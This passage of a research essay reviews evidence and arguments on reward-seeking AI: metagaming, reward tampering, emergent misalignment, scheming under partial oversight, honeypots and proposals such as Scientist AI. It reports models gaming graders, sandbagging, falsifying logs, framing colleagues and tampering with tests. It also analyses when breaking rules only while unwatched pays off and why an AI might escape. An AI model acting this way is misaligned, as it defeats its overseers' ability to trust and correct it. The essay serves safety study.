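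The documents did work as intended in another experiment, where they created a new association instead of contradicting an old one. A grader's preference for a type of quotation mark is presumably new to a model, so existing associations probably affect the results on coding style less than those on honesty. A model may already associate graders with finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership with honesty, and half of the honesty documents were meant to reverse this.

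The evidence is also narrow. It comes mostly from short coding tasks, and the trend comes from a single training run without safety training. In a comment on the LessWrong post *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a reader points out that the released o3 scored lower than the late checkpoint, probably because of safety training in between.

The gap also doesn't show why a model cares about the grader. In Mallen's terms, the model could be a fitness-seeker that wants approval for its own sake or a schemer that is protecting some other goal. The model's reasoning doesn't settle this either. According to the same LessWrong post, nearly any conversation with the late checkpoint set off layers of speculation about the test's real purpose, which could support almost any interpretation.

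### Reasoning about graders, written and unwritten

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines such speculation in the same training run. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. A metagaming model isn't necessarily seeking reward, since it can reason about the grader and then ignore it.

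Researchers found that metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests during o3's training. The share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. The model also searched more often for a grader it assumed was there. In one task, the share of answers with metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

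Successful cheating remained very rare throughout this part of the training. This suggests that reward-seeking can develop even when graders rarely reward cheating. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think that reasoning about graders is useful for earning reward in general, which fits the earlier argument that a habit can spread if it helps a little in many tasks.

Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released:

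- On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.
- On a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.
- On a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the last result means that the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. They also found metagaming in ordinary use, though in only about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a LessWrong post that re-examines the published examples, doesn't accept their reading of the transcripts and writes that metagaming has "supposedly" occurred in them.

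Anthropic has looked for reasoning that its models don't write down. Højmark and colleagues summarise several of its 2026 system cards, the reports a developer publishes about a new model. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found that internal patterns differed between tasks that were easier to exploit and those that were harder, and the difference grew during training. When they suppressed the pattern associated with graders, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

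In a shorter account of their work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues describe these as findings about grader awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking. That seems right for the monitor, since a model can know about a grader without trying to satisfy it. The Fable 5 experiment comes closer to measuring reward-seeking because intervening on the pattern changed the model's behaviour. It still doesn't show whether the model would favour the grader or the user if the two disagreed.

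According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Both cases are specification gaming, because the scoring process stayed intact. METR also investigated the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

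### From flattery to tampering

The best-known experiment on reward tampering is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming. The early tasks rewarded it for agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then put the model in a new situation where it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

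The trained model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. A model without this training never did so in 100,000 trials. Turner cites 8 in about 33,000 as evidence that models don't care to tamper. He may have meant the 7 trials in which the model also changed the tests that could have exposed the edit. Either count supports his point that tampering was very rare.

The experiment shows that rewarding a model for gaming its tasks can lead it to tamper with its reward, even if it was never rewarded for tampering. Denison and colleagues also found that retraining the model not to game the early tasks reduced tampering without eliminating it. But they designed the series of tasks to encourage gaming, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary training would have this effect.

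Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reach a similar judgement in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies and rated the case for reward hacking "weakly plausible", because tampering was rare and nobody had confirmed that it emerges under natural conditions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. It covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the checks on newer models described above.

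### From cheating to wider misalignment

Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves when no reward is available. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with tests they could exploit. According to Jose and Stastny, models that learned to cheat went on to cooperate with malicious people, sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault produces much broader ones.

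MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented most of this misalignment through inoculation prompting, which meant changing the training prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but it didn't become broadly misaligned. The grader rewarded the same cheating with and without the prompt, so reward alone can't explain the difference. The effect seems to depend on what the cheating implies about the model. Rewarding a model for cheating against its instructions may strengthen a generally untrustworthy character, as the simulator view would predict, while there is less reason for the rest of its character to change if the cheating is permitted.

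Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that correct code would fail, and described possible cheats in the prompt. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end of training. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned. One evaluation gave the model a chance to frame a colleague for a financial violation to expand its own role.

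With an inoculation prompt, the models that cheated were about as well aligned as those that never did. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested, so the remedy may depend on the model or the set-up. The two main results also fit OpenAI's observations of o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests on o3 and found no emergent misalignment, as one would expect if cheating had rarely succeeded.

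Training here rewarded specification gaming, but the wider misalignment that followed is different, because a model gets no reward for framing a colleague in an evaluation. A pure reward-seeker would have a reason to do so only if it believed some grader would approve.

### What would refute Turner's prediction

A refutation would need a model that, without instructions or examples, usually chose reward over the task and also interfered with the reward signal. None of these experiments shows a model doing all of this.

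| Result | What it shows | Why it doesn't refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The Mixtral teacher that learned to stay silent | Specification gaming | It left the reward process alone |
| Højmark and colleagues on o3 | Reward-seeking | The model tried to please the grader, not to alter it |
| Redwood's models that edited test files | Reward tampering, if those files set the reward | The evidence covers only coding tasks |
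| System cards for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Grader awareness, with some signs of reward-seeking in Fable 5 | They don't report a choice between reward and task |
| Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol | Specification gaming | The scoring process stayed intact |
| *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | Reward tampering | The rate was far below 70%, after training designed to encourage gaming |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues; Jose and Stastny | Specification gaming, then wider misalignment | The wider misalignment wasn't aimed at reward |

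The late o3 checkpoint's 87% is above Turner's threshold, but it doesn't measure how often the model chose reward over the task, because the model broke its promise in order to finish the task. The request for an odd number was closer to the choice Turner describes, since the model gave up the task for the grader's approval. However, that was a selected example, and the model didn't interfere with the grader.

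Redwood's models are the most serious challenge. Unit tests graded their work, and they learned from reward to tamper with the files that decided it. Turner might answer that they had learned a narrow trick for passing tests and had no interest in the reward signal itself. The larger gap that Højmark and colleagues measured in these models counts against that answer, because it shows that the models' beliefs about the grader also affected choices unrelated to the trick. But neither result shows that the models would choose reward over the task in other kinds of work.

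A decisive experiment could combine the two methods. Researchers would start with a model that had been through ordinary reinforcement learning, with no hints about cheating. They would train one copy on documents saying that the register sets its reward, and another on documents saying that the register is an unused log. Both copies would then choose between doing the work and rewriting the register in many kinds of task. If the first copy rewrote the register more than 70% of the time and the second almost never did, Turner's prediction would be wrong.

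## Whether explicit reward maximisers are more dangerous

The language models in the experiments responded to what they believed a grader wanted, but none of them clearly worked out which action would bring the most reward and took it for that reason. Whether this is reassuring depends on what makes an AI system dangerous, and people disagree about that. Some blame training on reward, some long-range planning, and some think any capable system with goals of its own is dangerous.

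### Goals written in English

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues that agents built from language models are much safer than agents trained by reinforcement learning. These language agents are programs that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals, beliefs and plans as English sentences. The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built. Each resident has a written backstory. The program records what the resident observes, then uses the language model to select the memories that matter and write a plan for the day. One resident, whose goal was to run in a local election, spent the day asking neighbours for votes.

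Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design avoids two failures and makes a third problem manageable. The first failure is a badly chosen reward. Popov and colleagues wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent would get the instruction in English, and its language model can distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it. The second failure is goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in an environment where keys were scarce, and it kept collecting keys even when it had far more than it needed. Someone can tell a language agent what the keys are for. The third problem is that neural networks are hard to understand, but anyone can read a language agent's plans.

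To estimate the effect, they start from four probabilities that Joe Carlsmith gave in 2021, each conditional on the previous ones and on somebody building artificial general intelligence (AGI). They then reduce the first three, greatly in one example and modestly in another.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is much harder to build AGI that is very unlikely to seek power than to build equally capable AGI without that safeguard | 40% | 4% | 20% |
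| Some AGI systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They succeed in permanently disempowering humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 9.9% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main claim is that the risk falls by about a factor of ten, but their examples give factors of 200 and about 5. They offer the numbers only as illustrations, so the mismatch matters less than the way the reductions combine. If the first premise is true, safe systems are hard to build, and the main reason for expecting language agents to behave well has failed. Applying the full discount to the second and third premises as well is then odd. They reply that language agents might still misbehave on fewer inputs, which justifies some further discount. Even without one, the large reduction to the first premise would give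 a factor of ten.

### What reinforcement learning does to the estimate

The paper treats language agents and reinforcement learning agents as competitors, and predicts that companies will prefer language agents because they are capable, easy to use and easy to understand. It also predicts that language agents may struggle with tasks that need practice or experiment, and suggests adding separate reinforcement learning modules for narrow skills. Developers have instead used reinforcement learning to train the language models themselves, so agents that are given their goals in English have now also been trained on many graded attempts.

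Part of the argument still holds, because models have become very good at understanding what a user wants from a goal written in English. But the argument also depends on the agent pursuing the goal it was given. For example, o3 understood a request for an odd number but answered 4 to satisfy the grader.

The argument that an agent's plans are readable has been weakened more. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that the underlying model might have its own goals by saying that nobody tells the model its outputs control an agent. Reinforcement learning on agent tasks removes this protection, because it trains the model to act as the agent. They also argue that any long-term plan would have to be stored in the agent's memory file, where people could find it. This is true of plans that depend on stored details, such as a stolen password. But a preference can be stored in the model's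 parameters, so a model that has learned to please graders can work out afresh on every call what the grader would like.

A model also doesn't always write down its reasons. Turpin and colleagues found that when a prompt hinted at an answer, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would justify that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could not reproduce this with GPT-4. But Anthropic has since found internal signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 even where the model wrote nothing about graders.

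The proposed safeguards hold up better. A weaker, trusted model could rate the danger of every plan, or the program could act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same thing. If heavy reinforcement learning returns the probabilities of the first two premises to Carlsmith's values, but checks like these still halve the third, the total is 4.9%, half of Carlsmith's figure. That reduction comes from catching bad plans, with very little from writing the goal in English.

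### Learning not to get caught

Steven Byrnes was much more pessimistic in 2025. He argues that almost every reward function in use will eventually produce an AI that schemes, meaning it pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to do serious harm. He calls these reward functions "behaviourist" because they score only what an observer could see, such as the AI's actions, its outputs or the state of the world. They therefore penalise only the lies that a grader catches, and no grader catches every lie.

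Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.8, while breaking a rule earns 1 if nobody notices and 0 if somebody does. An overseer watches most steps, and the agent can tell which ones.

| Behaviour | Average reward, 90% of steps watched | Average reward, 99% watched |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the rule | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always breaks it | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Breaks it only when unwatched | 0.82 | 0.802 |

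The selective rule-breaker earns the most in both columns. With 90% of steps watched, its advantage over the honest agent is 0.02. Thinking about a slightly unreliable grader had the same advantage in the earlier calculation, where the habit took about 54,000 episodes to grow from 1% to 50%. Watching 99% of the steps would make this growth ten times slower.

Byrnes argues that an algorithm won't necessarily learn "follow the rules" just because it is the simpler rule, since learning algorithms already cope with exceptions of this kind. A value network like MuZero's can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost has turned blue.

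Byrnes is also unimpressed by honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that developers set up to catch and punish an AI. A prisoner who has been through several failed escapes and harsh punishments will still walk out if the guards are dead and the door is open. Similarly, an AI caught by a honeypot learns that that opportunity was fake, not that real ones are bad. The example partly supports him. If the agent is unsure whether anyone is watching, it gains by breaking the rule only when it is more than 80% confident that nobody is. Honeypots lower that confidence without changing how much the agent would gain by breaking the rule unwatched. They could therefore keep it from breaking the rule as long as it can't tell honeypots from real opportunities, which Byrnes accepts as a form of control.

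In Byrnes's worst case, an AI in a laboratory would want to smuggle a copy of itself onto the internet, if it were sure of success, because a copy with money and computers could help it do almost anything. This could also apply to an AI that doesn't care about reward, since one that truly wanted to write a good scientific paper could use the extra computers too. Byrnes admits that this part of his argument isn't conclusive, since training often fails to find the most rewarding behaviour.

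He expects the problem mostly in the brain-like, model-based learners he has described, which can think of a new plan and see that it would work before trying it. He considers the older practice of training chatbots on human ratings much less dangerous, because it adds little ability. If developers push it too hard, the model produces harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" over and over. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers worries him more. Models trained this way already lie and cheat, and he thinks more of this training will dilute the good behaviour they learned from human text. His argument applies fully to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, which he did not think was true in 2025.

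### Short horizons and better overseers

One critic replied to Byrnes that training rewards actions only over a limited period, so it should favour a secret bid for power only if the bid succeeds within that period. The register supports this for an agent that cares only about the rewarded period. Stopping the overseer's repair brought more reward than working did, but only in runs of more than ten steps, so an agent with a shorter horizon would leave the overseer alone.

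Byrnes answers that a planner's horizon need not match its training period. His ten-year-old, for example, has a 30-year career plan. This is a good reply for agents that can imagine distant outcomes and find them appealing. It is less convincing for present language models, and Byrnes thinks that training them in short, self-contained episodes has limited the damage. He warns that developers might give up this protection to build more capable systems.

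Developers could also choose to keep an AI focused on immediate reward. Under a proposal called MONA, an overseer rewards each step according to where it seems likely to lead, and the agent gets no reward for what happens later. Byrnes mainly objects that this would make the AI less capable. His objection may underrate MONA, because people can often recognise a good next step that they could not have thought of. An AI that only wanted approval for its next suggestion could move a long project forward, provided it couldn't take control of the approval.

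Paul Christiano has suggested using reinforcement learning only with a reward function that becomes more intelligent along with the agent. Byrnes first objected that AI overseers would be imperfect and would probably scheme too. The critic replied that overseers only have to be good enough that the agent can't exploit them systematically, and that developers could start with an honest human and use each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next. Byrnes agreed that this answered his objection as written, and revised it to grant that good assistants might keep an equally capable agent from drifting very far.

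Byrnes still holds a narrower claim about what the agent would want if it knew it could get away with it. A small child who enjoys climbing trees may sincerely want to climb Everest, and it is easy to stop the child from going but hard to stop the child from wanting to. The experiments on o3 lend this some support, because its interest in pleasing graders grew and affected unrelated choices even though successful cheating was very rare in that part of its training. But Byrnes's conclusion also depends on a similar spread from small unpunished offences to a wish to escape, which nobody has shown.

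Another objection is that Byrnes's preferred solution may have the same flaw. He thinks human social instincts work partly because the brain's reward system responds to thoughts as well as actions, so an AI might need a reward function that does the same. A reader replied that an AI could learn to fake whatever internal sign of sincerity the function rewarded. Byrnes partly agrees, and says that some rewards of this kind, such as a bonus for curiosity, make matters worse.

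### A predictor with no goals

Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid the problem by building AI systems that don't pursue goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) criticise the two usual ways to train AI, reward maximisation and imitation. They compare a reward maximiser to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but, once fully grown, can take the fish from its trainer's hand. They don't think imitation is clearly safer, because people have goals and sometimes lie to achieve them. An imitator could also become more powerful than the people it imitates, by running faster or in millions of cooperating copies.

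They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. Dangerous agency needs all three, so removing any one should prevent most loss of control. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, has no goals and can do nothing except give probabilities. It has two parts:

- A world model proposes theories that explain the data. A theory gets more weight if it is short and if it predicts the data well.
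- An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories.

The Scientist AI averages over theories to prevent overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but the simpler one gets 80% of the weight. Under the simpler theory, a certain command will clear an old log, with a 1% chance of harm. Under the other, the command will probably erase the register, with a 90% chance of harm. A system that used only the simpler theory would estimate the risk at 1%. The Scientist AI would estimate it at about 19%, and a safety check that blocks anything above 5% would stop the command.

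The Scientist AI also differs from a base model in what it predicts. A base model estimates how a text will continue, so it can predict well by repeating a common falsehood. The Scientist AI treats the fact that someone wrote a statement as an observation, and the statement's truth as one possible cause of that observation. It keeps no memory between questions, and its training never rewards it for anything that happens in the world. Users can also ask about a world in which nobody reads the answer, which prevents the self-fulfilling forecasts that Hubinger and colleagues worried about.

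Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the system safer, because every well-posed question has one correct probability and more computation brings the answer closer to it. So far, however, researchers have tried the underlying methods only on small theories, using networks much smaller than leading models. In the short term, Bengio's group plans to fine-tune an existing language model to judge the risks of other systems' actions, so the first version would still contain an imitator.

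### Turning the predictor into a planner

One objection is that people usually want predictions to help them decide what to do. Suppose a user queries the Scientist AI for the probability that a worker scores at least 9 points over ten steps. It correctly outputs 38% if the worker works throughout and 100% if the worker rewrites the register first. The user then adds a few lines of code that run this query for every available plan and carry out the plan with the highest probability. The combined system is a planner, and it rewrites the register because that plan is certain to reach 9 points.

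If the code instead used the predicted probability of finishing at least seven jobs, steady work would score 88% and rewriting the register and then idling would score 0%, so the same code would select steady work. The predictor has no preference in either case. Whoever chooses what it predicts therefore sets the goal, and may choose badly. A more accurate predictor also makes the planner more effective.

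Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could make an agent by repeatedly asking the system what to do next, and that choosing plans with a high predicted probability of success might mimic reward maximisation. Their main technical answer is to use a second copy of the system as a guardrail. It estimates the probability that releasing the first copy's answer would cause harm, and blocks the answer if that probability is too high. The guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks. They add that technical measures alone aren't enough, and that laws and international treaties will also be necessary.

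Despite this objection, Scientist AI could still prevent a system from acquiring goals by accident, though it would leave people free to give the system goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see accidental goals as the greater danger. They worry that a question-answering model might develop goals unexpectedly as it improves, so they would rather invest in language agents, whose goals are at least written down. Bengio's group would rather build systems without goals. The disagreement depends largely on whether training for accurate prediction could produce hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that a theory with a hidden agenda would have to be longer and would predict less well, but they also say that the threat needs more research.

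### A ban on capable long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use long-term planning as the criterion for which AI systems to restrict. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time. They mainly propose that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

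Reinforcement learning agents with long horizons are the main example. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* points out that an agent that maximises reward and expects people to withhold it at some point has a strong incentive to remove those people from the process. But the definition doesn't mention reward. It would include a long-term planner whose goal was to plant trees, and exclude an agent that maximised reward only over the next few minutes.

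The argument for a ban instead of safety tests is that developers can't safely test whether an agent would escape if it could. They must either give it a real chance to escape or trick it with a false one. Michael Cohen said on the Center for AI Policy's podcast that tricks would work only until an agent could detect them, after which it would behave well until its release. Hundreds of successful tests on less capable agents would then be irrelevant. Højmark and colleagues have since measured a model's goals without offering it any chance to escape, which makes the argument weaker when applied to present systems. Their method still depends on the model treating false documents as true, so it may fail with a more capable model that can detect the deception.

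A more practical difficulty is deciding which systems the ban would cover. Cohen accepts that it would also stop some harmless planners and perhaps some very beneficial ones, and would relax it once there was a way to tell these from dangerous ones. It's less clear how the definition would apply to a system assembled from parts. Nobody designed the Scientist AI to make plans, but a user who adds a few lines of code to it has built a planner. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which would cover such a combination whatever its parts were designed to do.

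In the same interview, Cohen was much less worried about imitation. He thought that, unlike reward-maximising guards, a chain of AIs that imitate humans and oversee one another would behave much like an ordinary organisation of people. He described chatbots as an "unholy hybrid", technically reinforcement learners but capable mainly because they imitate human text. By his reasoning, they become more dangerous as more of their capability comes from reinforcement learning.

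### When a system is a blend

In *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, Petillo, Herrington and colleagues (2025) take the hybrid as their starting point. They rate agents as highly likely to become misaligned and simulators as a mild to moderate risk. They think tools mostly shift the danger to the people who use them.

Their example is an AI that trades shares and could profit from inside information. If it is mainly an agent, it pursues profit, and a penalty for breaking the law teaches it to avoid whatever triggers the penalty. If it is mainly a simulator, it does what its character would do. Most people stay roughly within the law but may give in under enough pressure, so a well-chosen character would usually refuse to use the information, unless the company's instructions put it under too much pressure. A blend of the two could behave either way, and they don't claim to be able to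 predict which.

Petillo and colleagues suggest that the order of learning matters. A traditional reinforcement learning agent starts with a goal and learns about people as a means to it, whereas a simulator first learns a broad picture of human values, and its characters then form goals within that picture. This is a plausible reason to expect better behaviour from a language model than from an agent trained from scratch, but they offer no experiment to support it. They also warn that fine-tuning on reward could weaken this advantage. A reader objected that human characters aren't aligned with their users either, since people have goals of their own. The reply conceded this and explained that the post had meant only safety from unlimited pursuit of alien goals.

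Will Petillo (2025) says in *Simulators vs Agents* that real systems blend the properties of tools, agents and simulators in proportions that depend on their training. If so, it is more useful to ask how much a system has of each property that the arguments about risk rely on than to classify it as an agent or a simulator.

### Five properties

Five properties do most of the work in these arguments, and different kinds of system have them in different amounts.

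| System | Horizon | Selection on outcomes | Values reward for itself | Knows about the grader | Close to human behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Whole lifetime | As strong as possible | Yes, by definition | As far as its percepts reveal | No |
| Planner such as MuZero | Search depth plus value estimate | Strong, within its model | Maximises predicted reward | No, in board games | No |
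| Policy trained from scratch | Often the period that training credits | Depends on training | Possible | Usually very little | No |
| Base model | None of its own | None | No | Yes, from text | Yes |
| Language model trained on reward | Often the length of an episode, perhaps longer | Grows with training | Unproven | Yes, from text and practice | At first, then perhaps less |
| Scientist AI | None | None, until someone uses it to choose | No | It could predict one | Explains people without imitating them |

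An agent's time horizon, or how far into the future its goals extend, matters to nearly all the arguments, and developers have some control over it. Cohen's sealed-room agent values reward for its own sake and could be extremely intelligent, but it gains nothing from events after its episode ends. A base model's horizon depends on the character it is simulating, whose goals may extend over an hour or over generations, so a single sentence in the prompt can change it.

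Strong selection on outcomes makes small errors in a goal more harmful, because a better search finds more of the cases where the goal differs from what the developer intended. This selection can happen in training, in a search when the system chooses an action, or in a filter that keeps the best of many samples. If a developer removes it from one place, someone may therefore bring it back in another, as the user did by adding code to the Scientist AI.

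Only the argument that an AI would seize its reward signal assumes that the AI values reward for its own sake. Byrnes's argument and the arguments about power also apply to an agent that wants something else. An agent that doesn't care about reward therefore lacks that motive to seize its reward signal, but it could still resist correction that would stop it from pursuing another goal, such as filing more forms.

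Today's most explicit maximisers are not the most worrying systems because they lack knowledge of the grader. MuZero searches hard for reward, but its model of the world covers only the game, not the computer that keeps the score. A base model's training text contains a great deal about computers and graders, but its actions are not selected for their results. A language model trained on reward combines that knowledge with selection for results. A planner like MuZero with the same knowledge and a long horizon would be more dangerous than the language model, because it would search for the most rewarding plan in every new situation and would have no habits from human text to restrain it.

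Those habits bring risks as well as benefits. People lie and seek power, but they do so in ways that other people understand, and most stop well short of taking over the world. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent that mines the seabed, out of contact with its owners, and discovers an unknown intelligent species that the mining harms. They admit that the agent might carry on mining, but they think that a human might too, and that the agent would at least leave reasons that people could read. Human-like behaviour gives less protection in a system that can act much faster than any person or run in a million copies, and it gives the least where further training has replaced it with whatever behaviour scored well.
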